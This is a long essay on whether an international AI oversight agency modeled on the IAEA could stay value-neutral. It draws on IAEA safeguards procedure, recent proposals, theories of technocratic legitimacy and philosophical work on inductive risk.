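# Can a technical agency modeled on the IAEA stay value-neutral on AI?

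## What does the IAEA do, and what would an AI version of it do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and it checks that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, are mostly bookkeeping, inspection and laboratory analysis. Since 2023, technology executives, diplomats and academics have repeatedly named the IAEA as the model for an international body that would inspect and test advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the appeal is the agency's reputation for technical work that is separate from politics. Whether an AI agency could earn the same reputation depends on what the IAEA's staff do and what they leave to governments.

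In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and came into force the following year. The Statute still reflects the founders' plan for a fuel bank. One article makes the agency responsible for storing donated material and guarding it against bad weather, sabotage and "forcible seizure". Safeguards were mainly a condition of help. A country that took the agency's uranium or equipment had to let inspectors see what it did with them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, created a broader duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains that Article III of the NPT requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept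 comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty.

### The three organs

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. It approves the budget, admits new members and can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. It has little role in ordinary safeguards cases.

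The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, matters far more. The General Conference elects 22 of them under regional quotas. The outgoing Board picks the other 13 using a technical criterion in the Statute. It chooses the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member of any region that the ten leave out. A large nuclear industry therefore gives a government a good chance of a lasting seat. Each state on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides nearly everything except the budget.

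The third organ is the Secretariat, the professional staff under a Director General (in 2026, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi). The Statute requires the agency to hire above all for efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The agency's claim to be a technical body rests on these clauses, which protect the staff from any single government but leave them answerable to governments acting together. The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval, and the Director General works "subject to the control of the Board of Governors".

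### One case, from declaration to Security Council

An imaginary country has a small nuclear fuel industry and a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. If things go badly, its case passes through seven steps.

1. Declaration (government). The state tells the agency what nuclear material it holds, where and in what form, and hands over the designs of the plants that handle it.

2. Accounting (the state's plant operators, with agency experts checking). Operators log every delivery and shipment, and at intervals they take stock. Suppose the plant opened the period with 900 kilograms of uranium, took in 300 and shipped out 280. The books then call for 920. If the stocktake finds 917, three kilograms are unaccounted for. No scale is perfect, so a small gap is normal and proves nothing by itself.

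3. Inspection and sampling (experts). Inspectors compare the books with the containers, weigh some items, take samples for the laboratory, and leave seals and cameras behind. On paper the Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" that bear on the material; in practice the agreement with each state sets narrower limits, and the state may send escorts. Inspectors also need the state to open the door. Since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged ones, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *World News September 10 2026* (2026).

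4. Evaluation (experts). Analysts in Vienna set the declaration against what the inspectors found and against other information, such as satellite images, and they ask the state to explain whatever does not fit. A mismatch can come from a clerical slip, a bad instrument or a hidden programme, and much of the staff's judgement goes into telling these apart.

5. Report (experts). The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

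6. Vote (governments). The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it finds that it has, it calls on the state to put things right.

7. Referral (governments). The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back. Anything harsher, such as sanctions, is up to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

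Article XII.C of the Statute governs everything from the inspectors' report onwards. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as, in theory, "clear, straightforward, and automatic", because the verb at each stage is "shall": the inspectors shall report, the Board shall refer. But the Board only has to refer what it "finds to have occurred", and no clause obliges a government to vote for a finding. The Statute also doesn't define non-compliance, since its list of definitions covers only types of nuclear material. Inspectors therefore have to recognise non-compliance before they can report it, and governments have to find it before they can act on it, without a definition in the Statute to apply.

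The article also does not fix the timing. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides Article XII.C into numbered steps, treats the Board's formal finding as a separate step, and says the Board can take the last three steps together or one after another. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but reported it to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Few cases get that far. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to that point.

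The line between experts and governments is therefore real, and it falls between the Director General's report and the Board's vote. But governments commission some of the expert work. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the Director General on Iran, opens by noting that the Board requested it in a resolution of November 2025. Governments also use the experts' standing to support their case. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, Kitsell (2025), the British ambassador, introduced a resolution on Iran for four Western states, and began by thanking the Director General for his reports and commending the agency's "professionalism and independence".

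### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers up to four jobs: inspecting data centres, testing models, setting standards and sharing the benefits of AI. Few people who use it want all four, and they disagree a good deal about how much power the agency should have.

Inspecting data centres is the closest match to what the IAEA does. A data centre is a building full of specialised chips, and the most capable AI models are trained in very large ones. Inspectors could count the chips, monitor electricity use and check that nobody trains a model above an agreed size. Three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) that tracking energy and compute, the processing power that goes into a model, could make such an agency workable. The most demanding version comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the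 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. They want Washington and Beijing to lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs and limit certain kinds of research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties would not trust one another.

Testing an AI model means running a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. The testers first choose a harm, such as an attack on a power company's computers. They build tasks that represent parts of that harm, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. They run the model on the tasks, usually with tools and many attempts, and score the results. For some harms, they compare a group of people who have the model's help with a group who don't, and the difference is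 the model's "uplift". Then they compare the result with a capability threshold, a level at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply.

AI companies already tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model was the first to reach what the company calls its "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards at that level, both during development and before release. The US government also took part, through a voluntary review that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. An international agency would take over some of this work, or at least check it. Unlike the IAEA, it might also have to decide where to set the threshold, which is more open to dispute than the weight of a uranium sample.

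Setting standards is the least contentious job. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI. Their agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common methods for safety testing and incident reporting, and help poorer governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. They write that scientists and engineers should supply the evidence but "cannot be asked to resolve distributional and political questions alone".

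The fourth job, sharing benefits, copies the 1957 bargain, in which countries got help with nuclear technology in return for accepting inspection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an AI version in which countries and companies that follow the rules get access to the technology. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices its use.

Some of these proposals would create a body stronger than the one they name as their model. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted an authority that could "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security". IAEA inspectors have no comparable power over a country's nuclear industry; they report what they find, and governments decide what to do about it. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an umbrella treaty, stays closer to the IAEA model. It suggests a council for key political decisions, a separate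 commission for scientific advice, and an agency to set standards and monitor compliance.

The OpenAI leaders also wanted to limit the agency's scope. They wrote that it should concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. This is an early form of the claim to neutrality, which holds that experts can rule on danger but should stay out of questions about values.

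### The idea from 2023 to late 2026

The OpenAI post appeared on 22 May 2023. Three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters in New York that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He added that he could set up such a body only together with the member states, according to Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*. He could appoint an advisory body himself, and he announced that he would.

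The UN process has since produced new institutions, but none of them carries out inspections. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces how the advisory body's report helped bring about two of them. One is an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are meant to replace "hype and fear with shared evidence", in the words of the United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit*. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there. Both bodies would be useful to an agency, but they don't provide inspectors or a Board.

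At India's AI summit in 2026, Altman still said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" and stressed that it must respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a US-led body with China as a member. He suggested that it could grow from links between the US government's AI testing centre and other countries' AI safety institutes. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that White House officials had earlier signalled that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

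In June the heads of several AI companies discussed a standards forum with government leaders at the G7 summit in France, and Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credited the idea to Altman. He set it out in the Financial Times at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarised the plan as a forum that would set accepted standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". The IAEA was still among his models, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards. But the authority proposed in 2023 would have had audits and the power to restrict, while the new forum was closer to a standards body led by one country. Days later, Chesterman and Hall objected that his plan left out the UN. Both sides could cite the IAEA, which has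 an assembly where every state has a vote and a Board with seats reserved for technologically advanced states.

By the autumn, such calls were more frequent. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for international red lines on AI and for independent verification to replace companies' self-reporting. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that an earlier campaign, with more than 200 prominent signatories, had asked governments to agree binding limits by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed. In mid-September, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that has wanted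 an international AI safety body since May 2023. Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the IAEA's counterpart for chemical arms, which has its own inspectors.

At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN member states to establish, by the following year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Guterres is about to leave office after ten years, so his successor will have to hold states to that date. As of early December, no agreement on such a framework has appeared in the news. The closest signed text the article mentions is an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, which a number of technology executives signed in September when President Donald Trump brought them together.

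### Where uranium and AI differ

An inspector can weigh uranium, a given kilogram of it is in only one place at a time, and turning it into bomb material takes a large, specialised plant. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy without removing anything from the original, so a stocktake would not reveal the copying. Capability is even harder to measure. Testers infer it from performance on tasks, and a model that fails today may succeed next month when somebody finds a better way to prompt it or gives it better tools. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, raises roughly this concern in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), where he says an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

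Supporters of inspection can reasonably reply that chips and power lines are as physical as centrifuges, and that a data centre big enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. An agency could count these and leave the testers to assess capability. This approach works best for the largest training runs, and it becomes less effective as better methods let developers get the same capability out of fewer chips. An inspector who counts chips also learns little about what is happening on them. According to SiliconANGLE, outsiders can barely see into the data centres where leading models are developed, which makes it difficult to verify whether a laboratory is following any agreed rules.

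A second difference is that private companies lead in AI, while the IAEA's agreements are with states. Chesterman and Hall call AI governance "primarily a public-private problem", because every government faces a technology in private hands with little public oversight. This difference may matter less than it seems, since private firms also run many nuclear plants, and the state answers to the agency for what happens inside them. The same arrangement could work for AI if governments were willing to take on that responsibility. The American review of new models is voluntary, which suggests that at least one crucial government is not yet willing to do so.

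A more awkward question is who would face inspection. The NPT requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, exempting the powers that already had them. An AI agency could not exempt the leaders without leaving itself very little to inspect, because the most advanced systems are in the United States and China. Poor relations between the two countries make inspecting them harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.

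Finally, states disagree about how dangerous AI is and which dangers matter most, and so do AI companies. The Brussels Times noted that leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Disagreement does not have to prevent an agency from working. The IAEA opened during the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, with weak safeguards and no NPT yet, and the broad duty to accept inspection came more than a decade later. But governments in 1957 at least agreed on what they feared, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a nuclear weapon does. With AI, some governments worry most about cyberattacks or biological weapons and others about lost jobs or dependence on foreign firms, and an agency's staff would need to know which of these to test for.

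## What would neutrality mean, and why does the agency's authority rest on it?

Since governments disagree about which AI dangers matter, an agency cannot be neutral simply by taking the view that they all share. People who call a technical agency neutral usually mean something else, and they do not all mean the same thing. The word covers four claims:

- The agency's aim favours no contested way of life.
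- Its findings rest on evidence alone.
- It treats all states alike.
- No government steers it.

An international agency that tests athletes for a banned stimulant could fail to be neutral in four separate ways. If the stimulant comes from a leaf that people in one region chew every morning, much as people elsewhere drink coffee, the agency's aim is not neutral, even if its laboratory is accurate, it tests everyone equally often and no government interferes. If the drug is instead one that nobody defends, but the director reports borderline samples as positive because she thinks a missed cheat is worse than a wrongly banned athlete, her findings no longer rest on evidence alone. This is true even if she does it to every country's athletes and nobody told her to. If the agency tests athletes who live near its laboratories ten times a year and everyone else once, each result may be sound, but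 countries do not get equal treatment. And if a powerful government orders the director to double the tests for everyone and she obeys, the agency has lost its independence without becoming less accurate or less even-handed.

People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The Statute's ban on outside instructions supports the claim that no government steers the IAEA's staff, but it does not show whether an inspector's conclusion follows from the samples alone. The NPT exempts the nuclear powers, so the system as a whole does not treat states alike, but inspectors can still apply a given type of agreement impartially. The agency also has a duty to promote nuclear technology, an aim that opponents of nuclear power reject.

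Advocates of an AI agency move between these claims in the same way. When OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that such an agency have a limited scope, they were promising a neutral aim. In his plan for a US-led forum, Altman promises neutral findings and equal treatment but leaves open who would set the forum's direction.

### Why an agency without voters needs the claim

An international agency has no voters, raises no taxes and commands no police, so governments need some other reason to accept its word. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when the people it affects had a say in it, through representation or consultation, and output legitimacy when it raises the welfare of the whole community it applies to. In *Tales of Function and Form*, Jens Steffek (2011) traced the argument from output legitimacy back to the early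 twentieth century, when a few writers used it to justify handing international tasks to experts.

One of their models was the Allied Maritime Transport Council, a wartime body that the Western allies set up to coordinate their shipping after German submarines had made cargo space scarce. Ministers who attended for a day or two lacked the knowledge to solve the problem, and so did career diplomats. The allies therefore kept a standing group of specialists at work in some twenty committees, and national ministries carried out what the Council agreed. James Arthur Salter, a British official who took part, concluded in 1921 that specialists should talk to one another before their governments took positions. He believed that most questions have a just answer regardless of each side's strength, and that specialists were better placed than diplomats to find it.

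David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, developed the most systematic version of this idea, functionalism. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem. He proposed dividing the work into separate tasks and giving each to an agency that does nothing else. Two governments that disagree about borders or ideology may still both want their letters delivered and their epidemics contained. The task determines what powers the agency needs, a principle Mitrany called "technical self-determination", so the governments never have to agree on a constitution for the world. As the agencies multiply and people come to rely on them, political conflict should weaken.

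In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on why governments listen to such experts, Peter Haas (1992) argued that they do so when they are uncertain about a complex problem. They turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share a policy project and standards for judging evidence. The specialists explain causes and effects, propose policies and even help governments work out their own interests. Haas counted control over knowledge as a form of power. He also presumed that the specialists act from a conviction that their work will improve human welfare, so they share values as well as methods. AI specialists probably share values too, since people who spend their careers testing models for catastrophic risks are unlikely to hold average views on how much risk is worth taking.

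In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore named three kinds of authority that let international bureaucracies act as if they stood outside politics. As Louis and Maertens summarise them in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021), staff have delegated authority when they can point to a request from the organisation's members, moral authority when they appear to serve everyone, and expert authority when they have specialised knowledge. An IAEA report on Iran draws on all three. The Board requested it, the agency claims no stake in the outcome, and its analysts have seen samples and records that most governments have not. Barnett and Finnemore argued that expert authority grows as the experts appear less political, but they also called the neutrality of these bodies a myth. In many situations no neutral position exists, yet staff must still find one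 they can present as neutral or give up the claim to neutrality that supports their authority.

The argument from results depends on neutrality because good results justify an agency only to people who agree on what a good result is. Nearly everyone wants letters to arrive, so a postal agency can justify itself by delivering them. But suppose an AI agency delays a model by six months, which prevents some cyberattacks and also holds back a useful medical tool. Whether that is a good result depends on how much each effect matters, which knowledge about software can't settle. A body that makes contested choices like this seems to need the consent of the people affected as well as expertise, and an international agency is badly placed to obtain that consent. Venzke (2010), in *International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective*, doubted that skill at solving problems could make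 up for weak control by member states. In his view, independent bureaucracies are tolerable only where others have legal and political ways to contest both their goals and their methods.

### Who gains and who loses

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, offered a test for which decisions experts may take. By his test, experts may settle questions of efficiency, because they are looking for policies that can make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Politicians who answer to voters should decide questions of distribution, where one side's gain is another's loss. Majone (2018) holds that deliberation helps people find efficient solutions but is useless or even harmful when they are arguing about who gets what, and he cites Europe's endless discussions of farm policy as an example.

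Efficiency alone cannot determine how countries should divide the savings from working together. Suppose two countries each spend $10 million a year testing the same AI models, and a shared laboratory could do the work for $12 million in total. Sharing saves $8 million and can benefit both countries, so experts may properly recommend it. If each country pays $6 million, each saves $4 million. If one pays $9 million and the other $3 million, they save $1 million and $7 million. Both divisions are equally efficient, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds of fairness.

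Narrow decisions can also have wide effects. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) gave the example of an environmental measure that eliminates jobs, and wrote that only elected policy-makers should resolve the resulting conflict of values. Germany has a procedure for this in competition policy. If the Federal Cartel Office refuses a merger because the new company would dominate its market, the firms can ask the economics minister to allow it for the good of the wider economy. The minister must consider the Cartel Office's judgement and obtain an opinion from another independent body, the Monopoly Commission. Overruling the office is so visible and so politically damaging that ministers rarely do it.

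The IAEA divides the work similarly, with the Secretariat reporting and the Board voting. But voters can remove a German minister's government, while the Board has no electorate of its own. An AI agency would also soon reach the limits of Majone's test. A common format for reporting accidents would save nearly everyone trouble, but a rule that kept the most capable models out of public hands would protect likely victims of cyberattacks and deny the models to researchers and small firms that wanted to use them.

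### A short list of aims

Another way to avoid contested choices is to give an agency only aims that almost everyone shares. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposes this for the United Nations in *A political constitution for the pluralist world society?*, which describes a system with three levels. At the top, a reformed UN would keep the peace and protect human rights, and could not add to these two functions on its own. Below it, a small number of large powers, including regional unions like the EU, would bargain over energy, finance, the economy and the environment. Nation states would form the lowest level and keep control of the means of force.

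Habermas expects a world organisation to need less democratic backing if it is limited to protecting peace and human rights. Within a country, citizens can make hard collective choices because they share political values and feel solidarity with one another. In *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law still have a chance*, Habermas (2006) thinks that governments cannot extend this solidarity across borders at will, but he argues that peace and human rights require much less of it. People around the world react with the same outrage to mass crimes and wars of aggression. That outrage rests on a few negative duties, chiefly not to start such wars or commit crimes against humanity, and Habermas calls this common ground "slender but robust". An organisation that enforces only these duties does not have to decide whose idea of a good life is right.

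He still gives democracy a role, since the world organisation would draw legitimacy from member states that have elections, parliaments and open public debate. Without that link, he warns, dominant interests can impose themselves "under the guise of impartial laws". This is a problem for an AI agency, which would need China as a member. China's government does not face competitive elections, so the agency would lack part of this legitimacy from the start.

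OpenAI's proposal to confine an agency to existential risk follows similar reasoning, and it is fairly strong as a claim about aims, since hardly any government favours human extinction or engineered pandemics. But Habermas relies on shared reactions to acts that everyone can see, while an agency that tests AI models would have to act on harms that have not happened. Two governments might be equally horrified by an engineered plague, and agree that the agency should aim to prevent one, but still disagree about how much to give up for that aim, such as whether a 1 per cent chance of a plague justifies halting a useful technology.

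Habermas also separates "technical" coordination, such as containing epidemics or fighting organised crime, from political questions that involve fair distribution, such as energy and finance. AI involves both. A limit on training that makes a biological attack less likely also affects which countries' companies can build the most profitable systems. Even the short list of aims tends to grow. Habermas notes that the UN's human rights agreements now extend to the material conditions people need to use their rights, which again raises questions of distribution.

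### How organisations make themselves look apolitical

The early functionalists were less apolitical than their theory. Mitrany wanted to overcome the nation state, condemned the "pagan worship of political frontiers" and expected international bodies to create fair material conditions. Salter preferred cooperation that left national governments in charge. Steffek compares them with two Americans, Paul Reinsch and Pitman Potter, who, like Salter, expected the state to survive. All four considered traditional diplomacy irrational and saw experts as the remedy, but they disagreed about what kind of world the experts should help build. Mitrany's case for non-political agencies served an aim that many governments would have rejected.

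Potter made a more damaging concession, that every political question has technical aspects and every technical question has political implications, so a question's subject doesn't determine whether it is political or technical. He thought the difference lay in the method, "volitional" or scientific, and that governments choose which subjects to hand over for scientific treatment. On that view, AI risk is a technical matter only if governments agree to treat it as one.

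Steffek finds the functionalists' faith in science as a neutral arbiter excessive from today's perspective, and he notes that many people now see technocracy as a threat to democracy and a subtle exercise of power. In *International functionalism and democracy*, Theiler (2022) tries to save the theory by removing that faith. He accepts that Mitrany made no provision for democracy and assumed nobody would contest the experts' policies, but he treats that assumption as Mitrany's own addition, which functionalists can drop. Agencies organised around tasks could then make room for disagreement, though they would find it harder to justify letting experts decide.

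Louis and Maertens studied how organisations today maintain an apolitical image. They call this depoliticization, the process by which people come to treat an issue, a situation or an organisation as lying outside politics. Maertens spent three months in 2011 as a research assistant at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which sends experts to assess environmental damage after wars. A coordinator there described the assessments as "neutral and science-based". Yet UNEP's 2007 report on Sudan called for better legislation and for investment in environmental management to support peace in Darfur. At the International Labour Organization, where governments, unions and employers negotiate labour standards, delegates told Louis that they dealt with technical issues, not political ones.

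Louis and Maertens sort the techniques into three groups. In the first, staff claim expertise and turn a problem into numbers. In the second, they put advice into formats that look like plain information, such as factsheets, maps and lists of "best practices". In the third, they use time, by delaying a decision or making an urgent matter routine until the pressure for a choice fades. These techniques can make an organisation more acceptable to governments, justify a larger mandate, and help it avoid blame when things go wrong. Louis and Maertens do not assume that staff do this deliberately, since professional habit often has the same effect.

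Their survey of earlier research includes a case with clearer winners and losers, the anthropologist Birgit Müller's study of how the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) handled the dispute over genetically modified crops. The FAO positioned itself as an honest broker and framed food as a scientific and technological issue, despite opposition from many civil society groups. Müller concluded that in the 1990s the FAO ended up favouring the crops' supporters.

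UNEP's work became political when its staff moved from measuring damage to advising governments what to do about it, with the word "neutral" applied to both. Louis and Maertens do not claim that UNEP misread the contaminated soil, and these cases do not show that the organisations got their facts wrong. An AI agency could easily combine measurement and advice in the same way by printing a model's test score and a recommendation to delay its release in a single report. Louis and Maertens also argue, in *Why international organisations (apparently) hate politics*, that an organisation that hides the choices behind its work leaves demands for transparency and accountability unanswered and may deepen distrust of itself.

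### What rivals get out of it

Supporters of technical agencies can accept much of this and still defend the apolitical image, because it may be what lets rivals cooperate. A UNEP director told Maertens that the programme was "more accepted" by governments in sensitive places because it was "less political". A government that has just come through a war can more easily let in a team that measures soil than one that assigns blame.

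The argument is clearest in arms control, where each side has a reason to cheat and fears that the other will, so both gain from an agent that reports on compliance. Venzke finds strong support for this motive in arms control treaties, which often come with forceful monitoring. Majone sees a similar problem in pollution control. If each country enforces a common rule on its own territory, regulators will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and outside supervision makes each country's promise to enforce the rule more believable. For the same reason, Beijing has little reason to trust the American government's finding that an American company's model is safe.

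Majone goes further and defends depoliticization as a way to manage deep divisions. Societies split by language, religion or ethnicity tend to give more power to institutions that majorities do not control. He thinks strict majority rule in the European Union would have led to deadlock or even disintegration. European voters wanted economic integration without political union, so in his view they had democratically chosen to take much European policy out of politics. Steffek has doubts about the early technocrats, but he also defends expert bodies. His *Learning to love the technocrats again* (2021) argues that the Covid-19 pandemic exposed the weakness of governing by gut feeling, and that no alternative to international organisations has comparable legitimacy in such crises.

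Louis and Maertens report Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks's conclusion that organisations with specific, scientific tasks suffer less from political attack. But governments may give an agency such tasks because they already agree about them, so the agreement may be what protects the agency. Reinsch thought that functional organisation was feasible only where nations saw their interests as harmonious, and postal and telegraph agreements fit that description. Those agreements show that rivals can cooperate on a task they both want done, but not that calling a disputed task technical will make them want it done.

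The protection that lets rivals cooperate can also let them escape responsibility. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call it "laundering" when states have an international body do what would look illegitimate if they did it themselves. A poor country may accept loan conditions from an international lender but would resent the same conditions from its former colonial ruler. Venzke gave a harsher example in 2010, when a UN sanctions committee could have a terrorism suspect's assets frozen without court review. A government that wanted to hold back a foreign competitor could similarly use an AI agency's safety finding instead of acting in its own name.

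To benefit from a common inspector, rivals need to believe that its findings would be the same whoever paid for the tests. Knowing that the agency's staff are honest and independent will not reassure a Chinese official who suspects that its numbers reflect an American view of acceptable risk. Rivals do not need to share every aim, however, and they can tolerate some unequal treatment, as the NPT's members have done for more than fifty years.

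## Can experts measure a danger without making value judgements?

A Chinese official could distrust the agency's conclusions without thinking that anyone there is cheating. Since the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers of science have argued that even honest experts rely on a view of acceptable risk whenever they draw a conclusion from evidence. If so, an agency's conclusions don't rest on evidence alone, even if it has a good laboratory and an independent staff.

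Richard Rudner, an American philosopher, published the standard version of the argument in 1953. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that how strong it needs to be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Jeffrey 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*). Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, retell his example of two factories. One checks that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and the other checks that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The drug maker should demand much more certainty, although the statistics may be identical.

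Carl Hempel, another philosopher, named the problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. He also limited the argument by holding that values never count as evidence. The fact that a secret bomb programme would be terrible, for example, is no reason to believe that one exists. An inspector's values matter only in deciding how much evidence to require.

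### Where to draw the line

Suppose an agency has to either declare a danger or keep quiet, and its experts put the probability of the danger at p. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a missed danger M, each measured against having got the answer right. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of p × M. Declaring is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

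p > F / (F + M)

An inspector who thinks missing a bomb programme is 9 times as bad as making a false accusation should speak up once the probability of a programme passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A second inspector, who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad, should speak up at 1 per cent. A third, who remembers that accusations can lead to wars, might think a false alarm is 4 times as bad as a miss and wait for 80 per cent. (*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for making software report accurate probabilities, uses the same rule and the same 4-to-1 example.) If the evidence supports a probability of 5 per cent, only the second inspector declares a danger, even though all three agree about every sample and photograph.

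The rule covers one decision at the end of an investigation. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that researchers run the same kind of risk much earlier, when they choose a method, classify what they see and pick background assumptions. Her main case is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. Pathologists read those slides three times, first for the original study, then in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. Each reading of the same slides produced a different tumour count. The seven pathologists of 1990 had a newer classification system that was meant to be clearer, but they still disagreed and settled doubtful slides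 by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, while one who calls them all malignant will raise more false alarms, and industry will pay for regulation it may not need. The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologist which rats received the chemical, but this could not fully work here. The livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage that an expert would recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers. A bigger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

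The slides show that the experts' values could have affected their judgements. They don't show that this happened, since pathologists also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as differences in training. But Douglas's claim is about what scientists ought to do. People act on what scientists tell them, so in her view scientists who can foresee the harm from an error have the same duty as anyone else to consider it.

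### Leaving the decision to someone else

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a test of whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys, so the doctor needs to be surer. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead reports a 98 per cent probability that the batch is safe, each can apply their own standard.

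Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 98 per cent is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 98 per cent, and can be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and admitted that it might be fatal. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confidence in them.

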